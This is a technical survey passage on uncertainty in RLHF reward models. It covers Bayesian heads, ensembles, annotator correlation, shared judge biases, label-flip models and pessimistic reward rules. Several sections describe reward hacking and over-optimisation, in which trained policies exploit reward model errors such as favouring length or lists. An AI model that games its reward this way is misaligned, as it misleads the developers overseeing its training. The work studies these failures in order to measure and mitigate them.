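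The concentration is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior on the win rate, the loss for a single pair is lowest when the concentration is 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With their preferred λ of 0.1, the best concentration is 82 for eight examples and 642 for 64. The formula doesn't depend on the votes, because the loss in effect counts each training vote N/λ times. For a pair with several votes, the same calculation gives the same concentration whether the judges split evenly or all agree.

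A real network shares its weights across pairs, so it won't match these values exactly. Still, the concentration mostly reflects the number of examples and a setting the developer chose, so it measures neither estimation uncertainty nor utility variance. A mean of 0.5 with a high concentration is not evidence that judges are evenly divided.

### Why error bars on single rewards mislead

Many of these methods produce an error bar for each response, but votes and decisions depend on differences between responses. Suppose the rewards of responses A and B have posterior means of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a posterior correlation of 0.95. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, so its standard deviation is 0.32. If the two rewards were independent, it would be 1.41. The probability that A's reward is higher is 99.9% with the correlation and 76% without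 it, even though the separate error bars are the same in both cases.

The rewards of two responses to the same prompt are likely to be highly correlated, because the responses share many features. Uncertainty about the weight of a shared feature affects both rewards equally, so it cancels in their difference. Votes between the two responses can't reduce this uncertainty, and no votes can reduce it if the feature depends only on the prompt. The error bar on each reward may therefore stay wide no matter how sure we are which response is better.

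Ignoring the covariance can also make the uncertainty look too small. In the earlier case where sources and examples always appeared together, each weight had a posterior variance of 0.51. Treating the weights as independent would give a standard deviation of 1.01 for the reward gap between a response with only sources and a response with only an example, but the correct value is 1.41.

*RewardUQ* uses a rule that avoids this second error but makes the first one worse. It gives each reward an interval of β standard deviations on either side of its estimate, then combines the top of one interval with the bottom of the other to get the largest and smallest plausible gaps. With β = 2, the gap between A and B runs from −3 to 5, and the predicted probability that a judge prefers A runs from 0.05 to 0.99. With the covariance included, the gap runs from 0.37 to 1.63 and the probability from 0.59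 to 0.84. The rule is equivalent to assuming a posterior correlation of −1. It is always conservative, but here it leaves open which reward is higher, even though A's is almost certainly higher under the posterior.

The correct calculation is no harder. For a Bayesian last layer, the standard deviation of the reward gap between two responses is √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where d is the difference between their features. For an ensemble, we subtract one response's score from the other's within each member, which cancels any constant that the member adds to all its scores, and then take the standard deviation of the differences across members. Chu and Ghahramani's 2005 formula already included the covariance between the two scores.

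### How the methods compare in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four methods with the same data and tests. It assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that all the randomness is in the vote, so the methods measure only estimation uncertainty.

| Method | Where the spread comes from | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| MLP heads | 20 small neural networks on top of a frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
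| LoRA adapters | 8 adapters, each with its own linear output | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks that switch off parts of a model trained directly on preferences | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation on the last layer of a frozen model | 32 billion |

The Bayesian head leaves out the p(1 − p) weights in H, so updating it as votes arrive takes less computation. In the example with 100 near-even votes, omitting the weights would raise the precision from 26 to 101 and halve the standard deviation. For votes that the model predicts with 95% probability, it would make the standard deviation about four times too small. The intervals use β = 0.5 for the Bayesian head and β = 2 for the MLP heads and dropout, so their widths are not directly comparable.

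The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons, and also trained on datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They started from either general Qwen3 language models or Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models further trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They used RewardBench for the final test.

A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

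score = CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W),

where W is the share of correct predictions, CT the share that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. For example, suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, confidently on 400 of them, and confidently wrong on 40. Its score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37. The paper also measures the average gap between predicted and actual win rates, and how far actual win rates fall outside the predicted bounds.

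The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the MLP heads on UltraFeedback. Model size and the starting model had the largest effect on scores. The two methods with a frozen language model improved greatly when started from Skywork, but did worse than adapters and dropout when started from general Qwen3 models. Larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns that the paper attributes to overconfidence.

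Calibration differed less. For the general models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the average error in predicted win rates was below 0.1 and the error in the bounds was below 0.01. The MLP ensemble failed most clearly on the general 32-billion-parameter model, where its error in the bounds rose sharply.

A team choosing a method should probably look for a good starting model first. But the Skywork models had already been trained on more than 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains, and the Bayesian head's posterior is updated only on the later votes. The earlier pairs shaped the features, which the method treats as certain.

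The calibration results are weak evidence that the estimation uncertainty is right. A predicted win rate depends on both kinds of uncertainty, so it can be accurate even when the division between them is wrong. The error in the bounds counts only violations, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would score perfectly. The main score penalises bounds that wide, but it doesn't measure whether intervals contain the true reward gap as often as they should.

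The simulation check from the previous section can test that by counting how often the 95% intervals for reward gaps contain the true values. But votes in an ordinary simulation are independent, so the test would miss overconfidence from treating one annotator's many answers as independent evidence.

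## Errors shared across comparisons

Most fitting methods multiply the probabilities of the votes, which treats the votes as independent. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the standard result for independent votes: if m randomly drawn judges each vote once, the estimated win rate has variance p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true win rate. In real datasets, each judge usually casts many votes, and the judges may all make the same mistakes. Treating repeated votes from one judge as independent makes the error bars too narrow, and recruiting more judges helps. But a mistake that every judge makes stays in the average no matter how many judges vote.

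### Many answers from few people

Suppose 50 people each compare 20 pairs of responses from a new chatbot and an old one. Some people like the new chatbot's style and others don't, so two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of one person's total is the sum of 20 variances and 20 × 19 covariances, each 0.2 times as large as a variance. That makes it 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as it would be with independent answers. Statisticians call this ratio the design effect. For m answers per person with correlation ρ,

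design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The 1,000 answers therefore carry as much information about the win rate as 208 independent ones (1,000/4.8). Near a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points instead of 1.6. A result of 54% is only 1.2 standard errors from an even split, though it would look significant with the smaller standard error.

Asking the same 50 people more questions hardly helps, because with this correlation their answers can never carry more information than 50/0.2 = 250 independent answers. Collecting the 1,000 answers from 200 people, five each, would make them equivalent to 556 independent answers.

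According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a rough idea of its size. Seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories, 20 from each of three match-ups between language models. The estimated variances between students imply correlations of about 0.06, 0.13 and 0.15 in the three match-ups between the latent scores behind two answers from one student. The correlation between the recorded votes is lower, at most about 0.1, which gives a design effect of up to 2.8 for 20 answers. Seven students are too few for a precise estimate.

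Even a tiny correlation between votes from the same annotator matters when each annotator casts hundreds of votes. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, uses 2,696 votes from seven annotators, about 385 each, and computes its intervals by resampling individual votes. A correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of 4.8, and the intervals would be less than half as wide as they should be.

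### Regression weights need a different correction

The design effect of 4.8 applies to an average. For a regression weight, the design effect depends on how the feature varies within each judge's questions. If a judge's answers are correlated only because some judges tend to pick the response on the left, the design effect for a feature's weight is approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρρₓ, where ρₓ is the correlation between the feature's values in two questions for the same judge.

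If the feature is a fixed property of the judge, such as using a phone, ρₓ is 1 and the full factor of 4.8 applies. No correction is needed when the feature varies independently from question to question, because ρₓ is then 0. If the longer response is on the left in exactly half of each judge's questions, ρₓ is −1/19 and the design effect for the weight on length is 0.8. This balance cancels each judge's habit, so applying the factor of 4.8 would make the interval far too wide.

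This changes if judges differ in how much they like length. A judge who picks the longer response once is more likely to do so again, whichever side it is on. If the correlation between those choices is 0.2, the design effect for the weight is again 4.8. Randomising the order protects against position habits but doesn't remove the correlation caused by differences in taste.

### Ignored judge effects shrink the coefficients

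Leaving judges out of a probit model also changes the coefficients. Suppose a judge prefers the new response if β + u + e is positive, where u is the judge's own leaning, with variance τ², and e is fresh noise with variance 1. Across all judges, the noise u + e has variance 1 + τ², so the share of votes for the new response is

Φ(β / √(1 + τ²)).

A model without judge effects fixes the noise variance at 1 and therefore estimates β/√(1 + τ²) instead of β. If β and τ² are both 1, the estimate is 0.71. A judge with an average leaning then prefers the new response 84% of the time, but the new response gets only 76% of all votes. The smaller coefficient is correct for predicting the total vote, but predicting the vote of a judge whose leaning is known requires β.

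Collecting more answers doesn't remove this shrinkage, which can also make two datasets appear to disagree. With β = 1, the estimated coefficient is 0.89 for judges whose leanings have variance 0.25 and 0.71 for judges whose leanings have variance 1, even though both groups have the same average leaning.

If every coefficient shrinks by the same factor, their ratios are still correct. But if judges differ in their taste for a feature, the factor becomes 1/√(1 + τ²x²), where x is the feature difference, so larger differences shrink more. This is why, in the earlier example of responses of different lengths, varied tastes could be mistaken for each extra page adding less value than the last.

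### Errors that all judges share

Now suppose 100 judges score the same response, each with an error of variance 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of their average is

0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208.

Suppose each judge's error has variance 1 and the errors of any two judges have correlation 0.2. The variance of the average error is then 0.208 with 100 judges and still about 0.2 with a million. Averaging the 100 judges is only as accurate as averaging 4.8 independent ones, and adding more judges can never make the average more accurate than that of five independent ones.

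Annotators who work for the same vendor, with the same instructions and schedule, might share errors in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that averaging doesn't remove a persistent shift, even if the judges are independent. In one example, 20% of labels come from conditions, such as prolonged stress, that raise the chance of choosing a certain kind of response by 15 percentage points. That kind of response's overall win rate then rises by 3 points, regardless of the number of labels, so an even split appears as a Bradley–Terry reward gap of 0.12. These numbers are illustrative, since the paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it.

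The evidence is much better for language models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Ambiguous questions explain only part of this, since the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 judges on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

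On preference pairs from RewardBench, the panel of model judges was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model and a predicted 99.5% for a panel of independent judges. Across four datasets, weighting the judges by accuracy or estimating each one's error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the prediction for independent judges.

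Different prompts for the same model add even less. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, with an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. That panel outperformed each of its members, so a panel can still be useful even though it provides less evidence than its size suggests.

The story study shows how far such a panel can diverge from human opinion when its judges share a bias. Its combined language model judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers gave those stories 55% of their votes. All five judge configurations favored the reasoning model's stories, but three of them used the same underlying model. The result would look certain to anyone who treated the five as independent.

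### A bias tied to a feature looks like reward

Suppose an extra 100 words are really worth v, and every judge also gives them undeserved credit of b. All the votes then depend on v + b. If the fitted weight is 0.5, the extra words may be worth 0.5 with no bias, worth nothing with a bias of 0.5, or harmful, with v = −0.2 and b = 0.7. Best-of-three choices and linked comparisons don't help, because they also depend only on the sum.

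The data identify only the sum of v and b, so the prior alone determines how a Bayesian model divides that sum between them. An ordinary reward model has a single weight for length and treats all of it as reward. The error bar on that weight shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate, however large the bias is.

Separating v from b requires information from outside the votes. Researchers could measure whether readers of the longer answers solve their problems more often, or they could assume that padding is worthless. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) likewise notes that the Bradley–Terry model can't separate the contribution of content from that of spurious features. Its method identifies neurons whose activity tracks a predefined list of such features and reduces their influence on the reward. The list is the outside information, and the votes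 can't be used to check whether it is right.

### Label flips that depend on the options

Research on noisy preferences often assumes that some labels are flipped. If p is the probability that a judge truly prefers A and ε is the probability that a label is flipped, A wins a share (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) of the votes. A win rate of 60% could mean that p is 0.6 and no labels are flipped, or that p is 0.9 and 37.5% of labels are flipped. Telling these cases apart requires assumptions about how p and ε vary across comparisons.

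The simplest assumption is that ε is constant. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead predict ε for each comparison with a logistic model. Its features are the average length of the responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, along with similar measures of how predictable the text is and how highly the language model scores it. They alternate between fitting the logistic model and training the language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model.

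To test the method, they built a flip model from these features, reversed the labels with the highest predicted chance of flipping, and measured accuracy on clean test pairs.

| Model and dataset | Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| | Flip-aware DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | DPO | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
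| | Flip-aware DPO | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | DPO | Not reported | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| | Flip-aware DPO | Not reported | 78.8% | 78.9% |

Two methods that assume a constant flip rate did little better than ordinary DPO, reaching 48% and 54% on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped. But the test favoured the flip-aware method. Flips occurred wherever the simulated probability exceeded 0.8, so a model that located those comparisons could reverse their labels. In these runs the method used only the length features, yet its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. Human mistakes are unlikely to follow length so closely. The proof that the flip model converges also assumes that the true preference probabilities are known.

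Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found less reassuring results for RIME, an existing remedy that filters or reverses labels that strongly contradict the current reward model. They trained simulated robots to walk or run using preference labels from a program with access to the true reward, and flipped 10% to 40% of those labels. They flipped some at random and others on pairs with similar movements, very different joint torques or nearly equal predicted rewards.

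In the HalfCheetah running task with 30% of labels flipped, RIME's average return was 473 with random flips and 182 when the flips fell on pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards. With 40% flipped, the returns were 309 and 2. This is probably because neither label contradicts the model when it predicts an even split, so RIME has little basis for detecting an error. In the Walker task with 30% flipped, however, RIME did better with the targeted flips (498) than with random ones (363), though each figure is an average of only five runs, which varied widely. At least one of three methods with no noise filter also did better than RIME in 94% of HalfCheetah settings, 63% of Walker settings and 56% of settings for a four-legged robot.

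The flip rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much wrong labels reduce the agent's return. When a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balanced on a cart, 46% of its labels were wrong, yet the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 after the same share of random flips. Most of the errors involved nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. With a larger model that had 7% errors, the agent did worse than with random flips (−158 against −22), but the larger models had only one run each.

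Neither study covers a shared preference for longer responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues use only features that stay the same when the two responses are swapped, and Li and colleagues assume that the flip probability doesn't depend on the order of the pair. If two responses are equally good, such flips leave the win rate at 50%, but a preference for length raises it for the longer one. Modelling flips can help with careless or difficult judgements, but it can't separate this bias from reward.

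### Models and intervals that include the judge

The first remedy is to store an anonymous identifier for each judge, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Identifiers are useful even for simple adjustments. One *WorldJen* annotator marked 5% of comparisons "much better" and another marked 63%, so the same words clearly didn't mean the same strength of preference. In a version of ResponseRank that uses stated strengths, Kaufmann and colleagues compare these labels only within each annotator's own answers. However, a third of the comparisons then have no partner with a different label and contribute only an ordinary vote.

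A two-level model uses the identifiers more fully. One level describes a judge's answers given that judge's tastes, and the other describes how tastes vary between judges. In *Two-level linear paired comparison models*, Tsai and Böckenholt (2002) fit such a model with a Monte Carlo EM algorithm, which alternates between simulating the unobserved judge effects and re-estimating the parameters. Fitting this model corrects the shrinkage as well as the error bars. They also warn that identifiability limits how one can interpret the covariances between tastes, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

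Such a model learns about a judge only from questions on which judges with different tastes would disagree. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, worked this out for two equally common types of user, one who always picks the more helpful response and one who always picks the more honest. If the two qualities have correlation ρ across responses, the best possible guess of a user's type after one choice is wrong with probability

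1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π.

A choice reveals the type if the more helpful response is the less honest one. Otherwise, the type can only be guessed, with a 50% chance of error. After one choice, the overall error is zero at ρ = −1, 25% at ρ = 0, 37% at ρ = 0.7 and 50% at ρ = 1. More choices reduce the error, but slowly when the two qualities nearly always go together. After ten independent choices, the error is 3% at ρ = 0.7 but still 17% at ρ = 0.95.

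Kobalczyk and colleagues trained reward models on simulated data with correlations from −1 to 0.7. All the models came close to the theoretical limit, but their error rose with the correlation. They then used real responses from UltraFeedback, with simulated users who followed either the helpfulness or the honesty score. A model adapted to users significantly worse when the two scores disagreed in half of its training pairs than when they disagreed in 75% or 100%. Ordinary random pairs may therefore provide little information about how judges differ, even when every judge's identity is recorded.

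If a two-level model is too complicated, resampling whole judges still gives better intervals. The analyst draws 50 judges with replacement from the original 50, keeps every answer from each judge drawn, and refits the model. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. In the story study, 10 of 18 results excluded an even split when pairs of stories were resampled, but five did when readers were resampled. A model with random effects for both readers and pairs also gave five. GPT-5's overall advantage over GPT-4o appeared in at least 99.9% of the resamples of pairs, but was not significant once the analysis included differences between readers.

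Even these intervals are probably about a quarter too narrow, because seven judges are too few to estimate the variation between judges well. Resampling also corrects only the intervals and leaves the coefficients shrunken. It can't reveal a bias that all the judges share, because every resample contains that bias.

### Varying the suspected feature

In ordinary data, longer answers often contain more information, so a weight on length partly reflects the value of that information. Researchers can separate the effect of length, or of another suspected feature, by editing a response to change only that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair had been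 rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

Reward models and language model judges disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs, and reward models did so on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human labels. If each person has a 70% chance of picking the response that most people prefer, a majority of three picks it 78% of the time, so even a perfect model would disagree with that majority in 22% of cases. The training data offered a partial explanation for the models' preferences, since annotators had chosen the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two used it.

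Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled worse reduced the disagreement only modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The method is also limited by its use of human votes as the standard of comparison. It can detect when a model favors jargon more than people do, but not when the model and people share a preference for jargon that people would reject on reflection. Detecting a shared preference requires someone to decide independently that the edit added nothing of value.

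Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the responses, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere. They recommend measuring several suspected features in the responses the model produces after training. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had been tested this way well enough to establish success.

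## Acting on an uncertain reward

An ensemble or a posterior gives each response many possible rewards, but a training algorithm needs a single number. If the posterior is correct and the aim is the highest expected reward, the mean is the right choice, because the spread around it doesn't change the expected reward. Many researchers nevertheless lower the scores of uncertain responses, a practice called pessimism, because they don't trust the posterior once a policy is optimised against it.

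Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and a reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is then about 2.5 too high on average, and with 1,000 responses it is about 3.2 too high. A correct posterior would shrink extreme scores towards the average to account for this, but the mean of an ensemble may not shrink them enough. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy towards responses unlike the training data, where the scores are least reliable.

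### One formula for three rules

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. In June 2026 Hahami and colleagues showed that all three follow from one formula.

The analysis starts from the usual RLHF objective, which is the policy's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward.

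Now let r be uncertain, with distribution p. Imagine an adversary who may replace p with any other distribution Q, at a cost of β for each unit of KL divergence from p. The pessimistic effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p).

1. Define Q\*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to one. Compared with p, Q\* puts more weight on low rewards.
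2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r = −β log(Q\*(r)/p(r)) − β log C.
3. Substitute this for r in the total, which becomes β KL(Q‖Q\*) − β log C.
4. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary's best choice is therefore Q\*, and the total is −β log C.

The effective reward is therefore

−β log E[exp(−r/β)] = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

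As β grows, every term except the mean vanishes. As β shrinks, the lowest score dominates the average inside the logarithm, so the result approaches that score. If the distribution is normal, the series stops after the variance term, which gives Coste and colleagues' third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose five ensemble members score a response 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1. The variance is 1.8 if we divide by K − 1, as Hahami and colleagues do.

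| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Exact pessimistic reward | 0.43 | −0.52 |
| Mean − variance/(2β) | 0.50 | −1.60 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Exact optimistic reward | 1.79 | 1.93 |

At β = 1 the adversary puts 83% of the weight on the dissenting member, which lowers the average score to −0.50 and incurs a penalty of 0.93. At β = 0.3 the variance rule gives −1.60, which is below every member's score, so no weighting of the five members could produce it. The exact rule always stays between the minimum and the mean. Coste and colleagues divide by K when computing the variance, which would give 0.68 at β = 1 and −1.00 at β = 0.3.

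Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic reward, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument. They treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response counts as optimal, average it over the uncertain reward, and apply Bayes' rule with the reference policy as the prior. Uncertainty then raises the effective reward. For a normal distribution, it adds variance/(2β), the same amount that the pessimistic rule subtracts. Optimism can help exploration, but it favours the responses on which a reward model is most likely to be wrong.

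Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty, though they note that the two play different roles and could differ. That default can be extremely pessimistic, because with K ensemble members the exact rule is never more than β log K above the minimum. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 with five members. Setting β to 0.01 would put the exact rule within 0.016 of the minimum and imply a variance coefficient of 50, whereas they used coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5. The formula relates the three rules, but the right amount of pessimism still has to be determined empirically.

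### Evidence on over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score under the learned reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. To measure it, Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They trained ensembles of five smaller models on comparisons it had labelled, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels. They then optimised a policy either by picking the best of up to 12,500 responses or by reinforcement learning.

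In best-of-n selection with reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% without flipped labels and about 75% with them. With flipped labels, selecting by the ensemble mean still led to over-optimisation, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

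The win rates against policies trained on single reward models, with 25% of labels flipped, show how much of the gain came from pessimism.

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

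Averaging produced most of the benefit in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, the variance penalty added another seven or eight percentage points. But the labels were flipped at random, and averaging and pessimism both work best on errors that differ between ensemble members.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found less benefit with human preference data. They compared five-member ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. They used best-of-n selection to choose summaries and a larger reward model to judge them. The win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Averaging the members' rewards usually worked as well as the pessimistic rules, or nearly as well, and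 taking the lowest reward worked worse than the alternatives.

Some failures appeared in every ensemble member. After training for helpfulness, about half the responses contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length under a reward for quality and lost their numbers under a reward for factual accuracy. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

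Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra behind this. Write each member's error as c + u, where c is common to all members and u is the member's own. With J members,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

In an ensemble of five members, if Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, the mean's error has variance 1.02 and the disagreement is 0.08. If Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, the error variance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. A variance penalty would be ten times larger in the second case, although the mean's error variance is about a fifth as large. Afrin and Shihab also prove that c can't be identified from the members' scores alone, just as a length bias that all judges share can't be identified from their votes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion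 about policies, showing that a growing ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is best for the biased reward.

Searching over more responses makes the shared error more harmful. For well-behaved errors, Afrin and Shihab bound the average quality lost by picking the top-scoring of K responses at 2√(2v log K), where v is roughly the variance of the mean's error. Adding members can lower v only as far as Var(c), while the bound keeps growing with K. Increasing K from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the bound by 1.41.

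Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimated uncertainty without an ensemble. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses to school maths problems from GSM8K. A large prediction error indicates an unusual response, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512.

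| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and some of it on the other two benchmarks, where the best method was to pick the most typical response without using the reward. These results support avoiding unusual responses when the reward model is poor. They are weaker evidence for pessimism as a way of using a good reward model. A penalty on unusual responses also can't correct a bias towards a common feature such as length.

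*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a policy more conservatively on fixed data, by keeping it closer to a reference policy, can increase reward hacking when the policy is later trained on new responses. Developers often assume that such policies are safer to train further. The increase occurs when the policy reaches responses unlike the reward model's training data.

### Subtracting a reference response

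Each member's rewards include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which we have to account for before applying any of these rules. Averaging the constants adds the same amount to every response to a prompt, so they don't change how the mean ranks those responses, but they can change the rankings given by the minimum and the variance.

Suppose three members score a reference response 0, 10 and 10. They score response A 1, 11 and 11, which is 1 above the reference for all three. They score response B 3, 8 and 8, which is 3 above the reference for one member and 2 below it for the other two.

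| Rule | A, raw | B, raw | A, minus reference | B, minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.67 | 6.33 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| Mean − half the variance | −9.00 | 2.17 | 1.00 | −4.50 |

With raw scores, both pessimistic rules choose B, the response the members disagree on. The first member has the lowest constant, so it alone sets the minimum for every response. Subtracting each member's score for the reference response from all its scores removes the constants, and both rules then choose A.

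Eisenstein and colleagues address the problem during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. This is the centring penalty mentioned in the first section, and according to *RewardUQ*, researchers often omit it. The penalty acts only on training prompts, so the members' rewards may still diverge on new ones, whereas subtraction works on any prompt. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts each member's average reward over held-out responses to the same prompt, then takes the minimum.

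The choice of reference can change the decision. Suppose the estimated gap between A and B is 0.5 in A's favour, with a variance of 1, and the rule subtracts the whole variance. If B is the reference, A scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and B scores 0, so B wins. If A is the reference, B scores −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 and A scores 0, so A wins. The penalty favours the reference because the reference has no uncertainty by definition. A sensible reference is therefore the response the system would otherwise give, such as one from the policy before reinforcement learning.

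Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, build a reference into their estimator. They assume a linear reward and consider every set of weights within a confidence region around the fitted weights ŵ. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest average reward over that region:

(φ − v)·ŵ − f √((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v)).

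Here φ is the average of the policy's features and v is the reference vector. Σ is the average outer product of the feature differences in the comparisons, f sets the size of the region, and λ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible.

In their example, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so votes between them give information only about the second weight. With v = 0 and λ = 0.0001, the square root is about 100 for both responses, almost all of it from the first weight, which has no effect on the choice. With v = (1, 0), the square root is about 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v. They also remark that subtracting a constant vector doesn't change the resulting policy. This is true when the policy maximizes the fitted reward alone, but the pessimistic choice can change, as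 it did for A and B, because the penalty depends on v.

They prove that pessimism can be necessary. In one problem with four possible actions, choosing the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the features of the best policy, relative to v.

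Zhu and colleagues need only one reference vector, v, because they score the policy as a whole. Features of the prompt have the same average under every policy, so they cancel if v is the average for a reference policy. A penalty on individual responses needs a separate reference for each prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty on a response's features with v set to the average over supervised responses. A single average across all prompts can't cancel the features specific to each prompt.

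Taking the worst case over a policy's average reward is less cautious than taking it for each response separately. Suppose one plausible reward function scores a new policy's responses to two prompts 2 and −1, while another scores them −1 and 2. The average is 0.5 under both functions, so the new policy beats a reference policy that scores 0. A rule that takes the worst case for each response scores both responses −1 and rejects the new policy.

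### Poorly understood or merely contested

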